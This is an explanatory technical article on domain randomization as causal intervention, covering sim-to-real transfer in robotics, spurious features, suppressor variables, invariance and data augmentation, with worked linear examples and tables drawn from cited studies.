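# Domain Randomization as Causal Intervention: What It Explains About Sim-to-Real Transfer and Spurious Features

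## What is domain randomization, and what makes it an intervention?

Domain randomization is a method for training robots and vision systems in simulation. Engineers randomly vary the simulator's settings throughout training instead of trying to build one simulator that closely matches reality. They hope that whatever works under so many different settings will also work in the physical world.

A robot arm might learn in simulation to reach for an object on a table, using camera images. On the first attempt, the simulated table is blue, the wall behind it is striped and one lamp shines from the left. Before the second attempt, the simulator draws new values, so the table has an orange check pattern, the wall is plain green and three lamps hang overhead. The right movement depends only on where the arm and the object are, so changing the colours and lamps doesn't affect it. After enough attempts,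 engineers copy the policy (the learned function that maps what the arm observes to what it does) onto a real arm, in a room that the simulator never reproduced. Roboticists call this step sim-to-real transfer, or "zero-shot" transfer if training used no real data. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a seven-jointed Jaco arm in much this way, with random table colours, table textures and backgrounds, while the random lamps in this example come from a 2017 experiment.

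Training a robot in simulation is cheaper, faster and safer than training it in the real world. But every simulator is wrong somewhere, and roboticists call the sum of its errors the reality gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, gives the example of friction, which simulators often underestimate. A policy trained in such a simulator may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. A policy can also learn to exploit quirks of the physics engine that don't exist in the real world. The review reports a consensus that better simulators alone will not close the gap.

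### The training objective

The list of simulator settings in one episode (one attempt at the task) is ξ, and the simulator draws it from a distribution p(ξ). *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version, in which each setting has a lower and an upper bound, and the simulator picks a value uniformly between them at the start of every episode. The reward function stays fixed.

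Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ under settings ξ, that is, the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes J(θ, ξ) for a single ξ. Domain randomization maximizes the average:

J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

Many vision tasks have labels instead of rewards, so the same idea becomes an expected loss. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) divides the settings into relevant properties x, such as an object's pose, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. A renderer turns the pair into an image o(x, e) with a label y, and training minimizes the average loss ℓ(o(x, e), y) over draws of x and e. The formulation assumes that x and e are independent, and much of the causal account depends on this assumption.

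Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well on it and still fail under rare settings. The engineer also has to choose p(ξ). *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies domain randomization to vehicle control, states that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator but makes learning harder and can produce an overcautious policy.

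### The experiment of 2017 and an older idea

Mozifian and colleagues trace the method to *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, March 2017). Tobin and colleagues trained networks to find an object's position from a single camera image. For each training image, they randomized the position and texture of everything on the table, the textures of the table, floor, background and robot, and the number and shape of "distractor" objects that the network had to ignore. They also varied the number, position, direction and shininess of the lamps, the camera's position, angle and field of view, and the noise in the image. They did not try to make the images realistic. Each texture was a flat random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern, and the images came from the MuJoCo physics engine's simple renderer. The camera moved only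 within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around a rough match to the real camera's position. Because they used a single image from an uncalibrated camera, they deliberately kept the table's height constant, which in effect reduced the task to finding a position in a plane.

They then tested the networks on 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric objects. The average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. This was still accurate enough for grasping, and a Fetch robot using two of the detectors picked up the target in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. Most of the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs, but networks with random starting weights did nearly as well once they had enough simulated training images, so the method does not depend on real training data.

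Tobin and colleagues also left out one ingredient of training at a time, and these results are more informative about why the method works. Without distractors in training, the error on photographs that contained distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, while the error on photographs of a lone object rose only from 1.3 to 1.5. A fixed camera raised the lone-object error to 2.0 centimetres. Leaving out the image noise made almost no difference. Performance fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 textures. In the case of the distractors, then, error rose mainly on photographs that varied in a respect that training had held constant.

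Tobin and colleagues attributed their success to variety, writing that with enough of it, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". This explains the success by coverage, without reference to causes.

They also named several predecessors, among them Sadeghi and Levine, who had flown a real quadrotor with a policy trained on varied simulated scenes. Muratore and colleagues trace the idea further back and reject the common belief that it arrived with deep learning. Their main example is *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, in which Jakobi (1997) evolved small controllers for real robots in very crude simulations. Jakobi divided a simulation into two parts. "Base set" aspects model real interactions that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. "Implementation" aspects have no basis in reality and exist only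 to fill gaps in the simulation. Jakobi proposed varying every implementation aspect at random, so widely that no controller that depended on one could score reliably. The base set aspects should vary too, but only enough to make controllers tolerate modelling errors.

The variation had to come between trials as well as within them. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues had added extra noise in the same way to every trial, and the evolved controllers came to rely on it because it was always present. These controllers did well in simulation but failed on the real robot. Episode-by-episode randomization remains the usual practice, although Muratore and colleagues note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification.

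### The causal diagram

Jakobi's reasoning is already close to causal, and a diagram can make it exact. Let S be the task-relevant state, meaning the factors that the right action depends on. For the arm, this is mainly the object's position. Let N be a nuisance variable, a factor that changes the observation but not the right action, such as the direction of the light. Both affect the image X, so arrows run from S and N to X. Another arrow runs from S to the right action. A hidden common cause, C, may have arrows to both S and N.

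Suppose a laboratory collects photographs of a real table. The morning shift tends to put objects on the left, and the morning sun also comes from the left. Time of day is a common cause of the light's direction and the objects' positions, so the light predicts where the objects are without affecting them. This is a spurious correlation, an association between a nuisance variable and the target that holds in training but may not hold in use. A model that located objects by the light would be relying on a shortcut, and it would fail once the shifts changed their habits.

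Causal inference distinguishes observing a value from setting it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The gauge reading is a good guide to the boiler pressure. If someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure does not change, and the reading no longer gives any information about it. The notation do(N) means setting a variable N from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the causal diagram, do(N) deletes every arrow that points into N.

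In symbols, the probability of a combination of values in the collected photographs is

p(c) p(s | c) p(n | c) p(x | s, n).

An intervention on N removes the factor p(n | c) and puts in its place a distribution q(n) that the experimenter chooses:

p(c) p(s | c) q(n) p(x | s, n).

The other three factors stay the same. Since q(n) does not depend on c, N is now independent of S. Suppose the object is on the left in half of the photographs, and the light comes from the left in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest. If we know only that the light comes from the left, the probability that the object is also on the left is 90%. If a coin toss decides the light's direction instead, that probability drops to 50%. Textbook interventions often fix a variable at one value, but the coin toss draws it from a distribution, which Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) call a noise intervention in *Selecting Data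 Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*.

With real photographs, the coin toss is hard to arrange. Ilse and colleagues discuss a collection of animal pictures in which cows stand on pastures and camels in deserts. An existing dataset only records what happened to occur together, so intervening on the landscape would mean taking a cow to a desert and photographing it there. In a simulator, the program can draw a random value, set the lamp's position to it, and then render the image. Nothing in the simulated scene influences that value, so the program has no arrow from C to N. This is a full intervention on the simulated world, provided that the program draws N separately from S. A script that always hung the lamp above the object would vary both but leave them linked.

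The idea of cutting a link fits a collection of photographs better than it fits a simulator. A simulator without randomization usually has one lamp in one place, and a constant cannot correlate with anything, so do(N) has no link to cut. Randomization instead adds the variation itself, which is independent of S from the start. Ilse and colleagues argue in an appendix that a hidden common cause ties lighting to object position in the task of Tobin and colleagues. They do not say what that cause is, and the 2017 simulator drew both at random. The claim is easier to accept for the photographs that an engineer would otherwise have had to collect in real rooms.

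### Visual and physics randomization

So far N has been something visible and irrelevant. Engineers also randomize masses, friction, motor strength and delays between command and movement. The same objective covers these, but the diagram changes. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) say that visual changes should leave an agent's policy unaffected, whereas changes in dynamics should lead it to adjust its behaviour. A heavier box needs a harder push, so weight has an arrow to the correct action. This makes weight a context variable, a factor that differs between episodes and changes what the robot should do. Randomizing weight is as much an intervention as randomizing wall colour, and it cuts the same kind of incoming arrow, but it gives the policy no reason to ignore weight.

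The division between variables a network can ignore and variables it must account for only roughly matches the division between visual and physical properties. When Tobin and colleagues moved the simulated camera, the object's coordinates on the table stayed the same, so the camera's position was a nuisance variable for their task. But the same spot in the image could now correspond to different spots on the table, so the network had to account for the viewpoint to locate the object. Mozifian and colleagues formally treat only randomization that alters how the simulator turns states into images, though they mention masses and friction in passing.

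### Who proposed the causal reading

The paper by Ilse and colleagues, first circulated in 2020, is mainly about data augmentation, the practice of altering finished images before training on them. They argued that a well-chosen alteration can imitate an intervention that nobody carried out. In an appendix, they applied the idea to the 2017 experiment, which they described as augmentation of the simulator. Later that year, Mozifian and colleagues, who cite them, made sim-to-real transfer the main subject. They distinguished rendering interventions, which are made in the simulator before it produces the image, from post-rendering interventions, which are made to the finished image. They also concluded, with support from theorems and robot experiments, that the random settings need not look realistic, so long as they vary along the dimensions that vary in reality. They observed that Tobin and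 colleagues had not specified which kinds of randomization transfer requires.

Domain randomization can also be interpreted without a causal diagram. Muratore and colleagues describe it as regularization, which keeps the learner from fitting one particular simulator too closely. They also offer a Bayesian view, in which p(ξ) represents the engineer's uncertainty about the world. The method is still in use, and *Physical AI*, an October 2026 monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers it in the chapter on training data, alongside adaptation to real data. The word "causal" has other uses in robotics too. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) lists randomization among the standard approaches to transfer and proposes causality as a further one, in which the robot learns an explicit causal graph in simulation and uses it in the real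 world. Domain randomization does not give the learner a causal graph or require it to produce one.

The literature often says that successful randomization produces a policy that relies on "causal features", but the phrase is loose. In the diagram, the arrows run from the state to the image, so a cup's position affects where its outline appears in the pixels. A network that works out the position from the outline is predicting a cause from its effect, which Ilse and colleagues call "anti-causal" prediction. "Causal features" is closer to literal in reinforcement learning, where Mozifian and colleagues apply it to the state variables that influence the reward, since the cup's position helps determine whether the arm earns a reward for touching it. But a policy that works from a camera never receives that position, so for such a policy a "causal feature" is a feature of the image that reveals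 the task-relevant state.

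## Why should randomizing a nuisance variable make a learner ignore it?

Domain randomization rewards a network for accurate predictions or high returns, not directly for ignoring a nuisance variable N. Randomizing N should still make the network ignore it, because once N is independent of the right answer, knowing N doesn't help predict that answer. This argument holds if N and the task-relevant state are separate in the image, but often fails if the image mixes them.

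### The argument from independence

As before, an image o(x, e) combines relevant properties x with irrelevant properties e. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* argues that if the label y is independent of e, minimizing the average loss should push the network towards predictions "agnostic to e". The paper proves a version of this for networks whose output is the sum of two parts, one depending only on x and one only on e.

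Suppose e is the colour of the wall. For any such network, we can compute the average loss for each colour separately, and some colour, e*, gives the lowest loss. We then freeze the colour part of the network at the value it takes for e*, whatever colour the wall really is. Because the colour has no bearing on the label, the frozen network achieves that lowest loss for every colour. The original network's loss is an average over colours, so it can't be lower than the loss for e*. The frozen network, which ignores the colour, therefore does at least as well as the original.

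The proof shows that one of the best networks ignores e, but other networks may be just as good. Slaoui and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of nine squares that had two equally good paths to the goal. The agent saw its position and an irrelevant number, either +5 or −5. An agent that takes one path on +5 and the other on −5 does as well as one that always takes the same path. Agents trained with both numbers chose the same path regardless of the number only 86% of the time.

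The proof also assumes that the network can access x separately from e. A camera image combines the two, and the paper calls the assumption idealistic.

### A linear example

Let Y be an object's left-right position, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model has two inputs. One is a blurry reading of the object's outline, X1 = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The other is the direction of the light. In the laboratory with the morning shift, the light tracks the position closely: N = Y + noise, with noise of variance 0.25. (The equation describes the correlation and doesn't imply that objects move the sun.)

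The model predicts aX1 + bN. Least squares chooses weights that leave the remaining error uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

2a + b = 1
a + 1.25b = 1

The solution is a = 1/6 and b = 2/3. The model relies mostly on the light because the light is the less noisy predictor, and the model's mean squared error in training is only 0.17.

In a room where the light is unrelated to the object, so that N has the same variance as before but is independent of Y, the model's error rises to 1.28. That is worse than always guessing the average position, which would give an error of 1. If the relation changes sign, so that N = −Y + noise, the error is 2.39.

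Suppose instead that a simulator draws N at random during training. N no longer varies with Y or with X1, and the equations come apart:

2a = 1
1.25b = 0

The weights are now 1/2 and 0. The error is 0.50, and it remains 0.50 whatever the light does later.

Randomizing N in only half of the samples halves its covariance with Y, so least squares still gives N a weight of 0.22. Ilse and colleagues warn that varying only some of the nuisance features in an image similarly weakens the spurious correlation without removing it.

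| Training data | Weight on X1 | Weight on N | Error if the correlation holds | Error if N is independent | Error if the correlation flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N never randomized | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.28 | 2.39 |
| N randomized in half the samples | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| N always randomized | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The table also shows a drawback of randomization. Where the correlation would have held, the randomized model's error is three times as large as it needed to be. Whether randomization is still worthwhile depends on how often the correlation holds. Suppose it holds in some rooms and N is independent of Y in the rest. The model that uses the light has the lower average error only if the correlation holds in more than 70% of rooms. If the correlation flips in the remaining rooms, the threshold is 85%. An engineer planning zero-shot transfer seldom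 knows these proportions, which is a reason to accept the higher but predictable error.

### When the label contains the nuisance

The argument needs a label that is independent of e, and randomizing the images doesn't always provide one. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* studies this problem in contrastive learning, where nobody labels the images. A network encodes a video frame as a short list of numbers, predicts the encoding of a later frame, and must pick out that later frame, which serves as the label, from a batch of others. If every video has its own random texture, the correct frame shares its texture with the earlier one, so texture helps the network find it. The label therefore depends on the texture even though the simulator randomized it.

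The remedy is to draw a new texture for the later frame, so that the two frames share only the physical scene. The paper tests this by encoding the same scene in two different textures and measuring how similar the encodings are, with 1 as the maximum. For images of a rope, ordinary randomization scored 0.86 and the remedy 0.97. For colliding solid objects, the scores were 0.69 and 0.86. A real robot arm then used the encodings to push a cube towards a position shown in a photograph. With the remedy, the cube finished 7.6 centimetres from the goal on average, compared with 15.3 with ordinary randomization. There were only 16 trials and the results varied widely, but they agree with the similarity scores.

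### A random nuisance that the learner still needs

In the linear example, the noise in X1 was unrelated to N. Now suppose that N is the noise, so X1 = Y + N, and that a second input is the nuisance itself, X2 = N. Let Y and N be independent, each with variance 1. X2 alone doesn't help predict Y, and using X1 alone gives an error of 0.50. But X1 − X2 equals Y exactly, so the best predictor puts a weight of −1 on X2, even though the simulator drew it at random.

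Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the same example to explain what statisticians call a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but still improves the prediction. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain it with a causal diagram in which Y and X2 both have arrows into X1, making X1 a "collider". Two independent causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known, just as knowing that two numbers add up to five lets you work out one from the other.

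Randomization makes N independent of Y, but for N to be useless, the two must also be independent once the rest of the image is known. Randomization can't guarantee this, because it replaces only the distribution of N and doesn't change the process that turns state and nuisance into an image. Wilming and colleagues work out the intermediate cases for a simple classification problem with two inputs. They show that the best classifier gives the second input no weight only if its noise is uncorrelated with the noise in the first.

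Judging the colour of a surface under a changing lamp is an everyday example. The light that a matt surface sends to the camera is proportional to its reflectance multiplied by the light that falls on it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which again gives X1 = Y + N. To recover the surface colour, a viewer has to estimate the lamp's light, usually from the surroundings. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists lighting and weather among the likely suppressors in image classification. In its medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but a good diagnosis still takes age into account because normal blood pressure rises with age.

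In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to name the surface colour of an object floating in a simulated room. They rendered each of 1,600 standard colours under each of 279 natural lights, so the light carried no information about the right answer. On new lights, the networks' median accuracy across colours was 80%. When the researchers removed six coloured patches from the back wall, the median fell to 40%. When they placed an object lit by one lamp in a room lit by another, it fell to zero. Networks that had trained under a single light did no better or worse in that test. Training under random lights had taught the networks to infer the light from the room and correct for it.

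A model may have to use a nuisance variable to be unaffected by it, so using N in this way isn't a fault in itself. X1 − X2 equals Y whatever N does, even if N later becomes correlated with Y. A model that ignored X2 would predict X1/2, which is Y/2 + N/2, so its predictions would change with the lamp.

Problems arise when the reading of the nuisance is imperfect. Let X2 = N + noise, where the noise has variance 1. With N randomized, the best weights are 2/3 on X1 and −1/3 on X2, and the error is 0.33. These weights remove only part of N from the prediction. If N = −Y in use, the error rises to 0.56. If N = −2Y, so that N varies more than it did in training, the error is 1.11, and the model again does worse than it would with no inputs.

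Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, describe this failure in general terms. If every input depends on the label or on the nuisance but never on both, the ideal predictor under randomization ignores the nuisance inputs. If some inputs mix the two, it can do worse than a predictor with no inputs once the relation between label and nuisance changes. To prevent this, they restrict the predictor to an "uncorrelating representation", a summary of the inputs chosen so that, once it is known, N gives no further information about Y. They prove that a predictor based on such a summary never does worse than one with no inputs, however the relation changes. In the example with the noisy lamp reading, X1 − X2 is such a summary. The best prediction from it has an error of 0.50 in every room, compared with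 the model's 0.33 in training, so the guarantee requires giving up some accuracy.

A learner that benefits from knowing the lamp will also use any clue to the lamp in the simulator's images. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, trained a network on scenes with random lights and found that it relied largely on shadows and shading to judge surfaces. They then trained the same architecture on images made by ray tracing, a rendering method that leaves more grain in dimly lit areas. These networks used the grain as well, and with every other clue removed they still corrected very slightly for the light, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no correction and 1 is perfect. All of these networks had to output the light as well as the surface, so they had more reason to track it than most policies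 do. But ray-tracing grain doesn't exist in real photographs, so a policy that depended on it would lose that clue outside the simulator.

### Unaffected outputs and discarded information

"The network ignores the lighting" can mean that its answers don't change when the lighting does, or that its internal features no longer contain any information about the lighting. The example X1 − X2 has only the first property. Its output doesn't depend on N, but an earlier stage of the model must contain information about N to subtract it.

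Output invariance means that changing only the nuisance variable in a scene doesn't change the predictor's output. If X(n) is the image of a scene with the nuisance set to n, a predictor f is invariant when f(X(n)) = f(X(n′)) for every scene and every pair of settings n and n′. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls this property counterfactual invariance and uses it to formalize a common stress test, in which engineers change something irrelevant and check whether the output changes. This test is easy to run in a simulator, which can render both images.

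Representation invariance is more demanding. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B and is zero when the two are independent. A representation R, such as the activity of one layer, is invariant to N if I(R; N) = 0. It is sufficient for the task if it keeps everything that the input X reveals about Y. For a sufficient representation, they prove that

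I(R; N) ≤ I(R; X) − I(X; Y).

The right-hand side is the information R keeps about the input beyond what the task needs. If R keeps nothing extra, it can't contain any information about N. When the input fully determines the label, the converse also holds, so a sufficient representation that discards all nuisances must be minimal, meaning it keeps as little information about the input as the task allows.

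Accurate prediction requires only that a representation be sufficient. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) points out that the raw image is sufficient, even though it contains every nuisance. A low training loss therefore does not show that a network has discarded anything. Achille and Soatto argue that other parts of training, particularly noise and the stacking of many layers, push towards minimal representations, so later layers should be less sensitive to nuisances than earlier ones.

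Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, found that image classifiers made contrast easier to read than it was in the raw pixels, even though contrast doesn't determine what a photograph shows. They froze two pretrained networks and fitted a linear model to their internal features to tell which of two altered photographs had more contrast. It was right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 62% for a linear model that used the raw pixels. Brightness was nearly as easy to recover, but hue was much harder. Most of the information about brightness and saturation came from early layers and faded in deeper ones. Yan and Huang favour the explanation that networks learn to measure such variations in order to correct for them.

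Sim-to-real transfer depends directly on output invariance, because a robot acts on the output. Information about N that remains in the features becomes a risk if engineers later train a new output layer on them using data in which N is again correlated with the task.

### Finite training and limited models

Everything so far concerns the ideal predictor, which a real training run only approximates. In a finite sample, a randomized N will be slightly correlated with Y by chance. In the linear example, the fitted weight on N typically differs from zero by about 0.63/√n after n independent draws of N, which is 0.06 for 100 draws and 0.006 for 10,000. If the simulator changes the lamp once per episode, a thousand frames from one episode count as only one draw. Tobin and colleagues saw performance drop sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures, which fits this account but could also be because a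 small set of textures covers too little of the real world's variety.

A model may also be unable to express the ideal predictor. If brightness is reflectance multiplied by light, recovering reflectance requires dividing brightness by light, which a linear model can't do with the raw values. Its learned weights will be right on average but wrong for most lamps.

In practice, randomizing a nuisance variable can reduce its influence on a trained agent without removing it. Slaoui and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart from images with random background colours. In the last hidden layer of the agent's network, the features for a pink background formed a separate cluster from those for a green one, even though the states of the cart and pole were the same. The agent's estimate of future reward also varied across backgrounds, with a standard deviation of 6.2, compared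 with 10.1 for an agent trained only on white.

Adding an explicit penalty for features that changed with the background, with the same training settings and number of steps, reduced the figure to 3.7 and produced an agent that scored consistently well across colours. The size of the network therefore doesn't explain the shortfall, since a better policy was available that ordinary randomization did not produce. The randomized agent also learned more slowly than the penalized one when the colours covered an eighth of the possible range, and ended with lower scores when they covered half. In a car-racing game with backgrounds of any colour, it failed to learn at all. *Active Domain Randomization* reports similarly uneven policies and attributes them to drawing the settings uniformly, when an agent learns much more from some settings than from others.

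## How does data augmentation imitate such an intervention?

An engineer who has only photographs can't go back and repaint the table, but data augmentation can sometimes produce the same image as photographing a repainted table. If it does, training on the edited photographs is as good as training on photographs from a real intervention.

### When an edit matches a change in the world

Ilse and colleagues use a causal diagram much like the one for the simulator. They add a variable, d, for the domain, which is the source of an image, such as a hospital or a type of landscape. The domain causes some features of the image, h_d, such as the colours of the background. The label, y, causes other features, h_y, such as the shape of the animal. A hidden common cause links d and y. In the example of cows and camels, this cause could be the country, since a photographer in Switzerland is more likely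 to find cows than camels, and pastures than deserts. A process f combines both sets of features into the image, x = f(h_d, h_y).

An augmentation, written aug, imitates an intervention on h_d if

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

On the left, the camera takes a picture and then someone edits it. On the right, someone changes h_d in the world, without touching h_y, and then the camera takes the picture. Ilse and colleagues call the condition intervention-augmentation equivariance, and it requires that for every random edit, some random change to h_d would have produced the same image. The original label is still correct because h_y hasn't changed.

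Shifting an image's hue is a simple example. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, so a hue shift rotates every colour in the image by the same angle. If the image shows a coloured digit on a black background, and the label depends only on the digit's shape, the edited image is the one we would have got if the digit had been drawn in a different colour.

The range of the edit matters too. Rotating the hue by a random angle from the full circle makes the new hue independent of the old one, while a shift of a few degrees leaves a red digit reddish. Ilse and colleagues measured this effect by rotating images instead of hues. They took three sets of handwritten digits, tilted by 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and trained a classifier to tell which set a digit came from. The classifier was right 93% of the time with extra random rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, 70% with up to 90 degrees, and 52%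 with the full circle. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, or slightly more if the classifier knew how often each digit occurred in each set.

The condition fails when an edit changes h_y. Mozifian and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a red goal. A hue shift might turn the goal blue, but the robot would still earn its reward for touching it, so the reward would no longer match the image. Flipping an image left to right can cause a similar problem. The flip doesn't change whether an image shows a cat, but it moves a cup to the other side of the table, so the recorded movement goes the wrong way.

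Whether an object's colour belongs to h_d or h_y therefore depends on the task. A robot that must fetch a cup of any colour should see cups of many colours in training. *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024) describes an agent that coped with new tables, new backgrounds and colourful distractors but failed when the target object changed colour. Recolouring the target can also make a task harder to learn. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) estimates that this effect was about 4 percentage points larger for one policy architecture than for another.

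### Edits that leave the answer unchanged

Ilse and colleagues require each edit to match a possible change in the world. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, require only that it leave the right answer unchanged. They treat the input X as a cause of the outcome Y:

Y = f(X) + ξ.

A hidden common cause affects both X and the remainder ξ. The aim is to recover f, which gives the effect of setting X from outside. Ordinary regression estimates f incorrectly because it attributes some of the hidden cause's effect to X. This error is called confounding bias.

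Let G be the random parameter of an augmentation, such as the angle of a rotation, and let GX be the augmented input. Suppose that f(GX) = f(X) for every value of G. Then Y would have been the same if the world had produced GX instead of X. The augmented data therefore have the same distribution they would have had if the process that generates X had included the random transformation. Akbar and colleagues call this a soft intervention, because it alters the process that generates X without necessarily cutting X off from its causes. The argument does not require GX to look like an image that a camera could have taken.

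For example, let Y = X1 + C, where C is a hidden cause with variance 1. Let X2 = C + noise, where the noise also has variance 1, and let X3 be unrelated to everything else. The true f uses only X1, but least squares gives X2 a weight of 0.50 because X2 is correlated with C. If an engineer augments the data by adding random noise to X2, the weight falls to 0.25 when the added noise has variance 2 and to 0.10 when it has variance 8. Adding noise to X3 also leaves f unchanged, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

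Akbar and colleagues prove the general version for a linear model with unlimited data. An augmentation that leaves f unchanged never increases the confounding bias. It strictly reduces the bias unless the directions in which it moves the input are at right angles to the directions in which the input varies with ξ. To reduce the bias, it therefore has to alter at least some of the spurious features. They advise using such augmentations generously, since in theory the worst outcome is no improvement.

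They then borrow instrumental variables, which economists use to deal with hidden common causes of X and Y. An instrumental variable affects X, has no connection to the hidden cause, and affects Y only through X. For example, an economist estimating how demand for a product affects its price can use a change in consumers' tastes, which affects the price only by changing demand. The economist first predicts X from the instrument and then regresses Y on that prediction. The hidden cause can't distort the result, because the prediction varies only with the instrument.

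The augmentation parameter G is almost an instrument. A program draws it at random, and it could affect Y only through X. But f ignores the augmentation, so G carries no information about Y, and many predictors satisfy the instrumental-variable equation. In the example above, the equation would force the weight on X2 to zero and leave the weight on X1 undetermined. Akbar and colleagues call such a variable "IV-like". They minimize the instrumental-variable loss plus α times the ordinary loss. In the linear case, this is equivalent to minimizing the loss under the worst augmentation with a variance up to 1 + 1/α times the original. With noise of variance 2 on X2 and α = 0.1, the weight on X2 falls from 0.25 to 0.04.

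The real-world test used a laptop screen that showed images of nine pixels and a sensor that measured the light. A hidden variable controlled two LEDs; one affected the webcam that recorded the images, and the other affected the sensor. The error score runs from 0, for a perfect estimate of f, to 1, and always guessing the average would score 0.5. Over 12 datasets, ordinary regression averaged 0.83. Adding random noise to the images reduced this to 0.71, and IV-like regression reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.66. Shuffling the pixels gave 0.51, which IV-like regression did not improve. The augmentations removed much of the bias, but even the best average was about as far from the true f as a constant guess.

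### Letting a classifier choose the augmentations

Both conditions leave the engineer to decide which features are spurious. Ilse and colleagues propose an algorithm that automates part of this decision. It starts with ten common augmentations: changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, plus rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing and two kinds of flip. For each one, it trains a classifier to predict the domain from augmented images and measures the classifier's accuracy on held-out images. It keeps the augmentation that gives the lowest accuracy, plus any others within the margin of error. If an augmentation makes the domain harder to predict, it has presumably weakened the arrow from d to h_d.

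They tested the algorithm on three benchmarks. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits at four angles, one of which they held out for testing. In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell low digits from high ones. The colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and they held out each style in turn for testing.

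| Benchmark | Selected augmentations | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with selected augmentations | Accuracy with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Hue, shifting | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are deliberately wrong, so a model that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy, and the result is close to that maximum. On PACS, the largest gain was on sketches, from 54% to 72%. Sketches have no colour, so a model that relied on colour did poorly on them.

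The accuracy figures support the chosen augmentations more than the method of choosing them. On Colored MNIST, the domain classifier scored between 50.0% and 50.4% with every augmentation, where guessing would give 50%. The algorithm ranked hue above rotation by a difference of only about 0.002 percentage points. On PACS, the classifier still identified the domain about 96% of the time after each of the selected augmentations, so they can't have removed most of the differences between the styles, although they evidently reduced the model's reliance on colour.

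Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications one usually cannot check whether an augmentation has affected every feature that the domain causes. It may also damage features that the label causes. In a simulation with five features of each kind, adding noise to all five domain features worked as well as giving the model only the features caused by the label. Adding noise to three of the five was enough to beat ordinary training. In some cases, augmentation still beat ordinary training when the noise also affected some of the features caused by the label.

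The last column of the table shows the harm from augmenting without selection. Random rotation alone drastically reduced performance on PACS, even though a rotated dog is still a dog. Ilse and colleagues suggest that models rely on dogs and people usually being upright, a clue that rotation destroys. They conclude that "label-preserving" is too weak a description of a good augmentation. This result is hard to reconcile with Akbar and colleagues' advice to augment generously. Their guarantee assumes that the image causes the label. In Ilse and colleagues' diagram, the label causes features of the image, and an augmentation can erase evidence of the label without making the label wrong.

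### Why randomizing every difference can hurt

An algorithm that searches for augmentations to hide the domain can't distinguish misleading differences between domains from useful ones. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), two years before Akbar and colleagues. They classify each image feature by whether it helps predict the label in new domains and whether it differs between domains. Their main example is a set of photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, in which each camera is a domain and the label is the species.

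| Type of feature | Predicts the label in new domains? | Differs between domains? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Yes | No | The animal's appearance |
| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| Robust domain feature | Yes | Yes | Savanna or forest |
| Spurious domain feature | No | Yes | Two trees in the background or three |

Generic augmentations, such as flips, randomize only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentations randomize everything that differs between domains. Targeted augmentations randomize the spurious domain features and preserve the robust ones.

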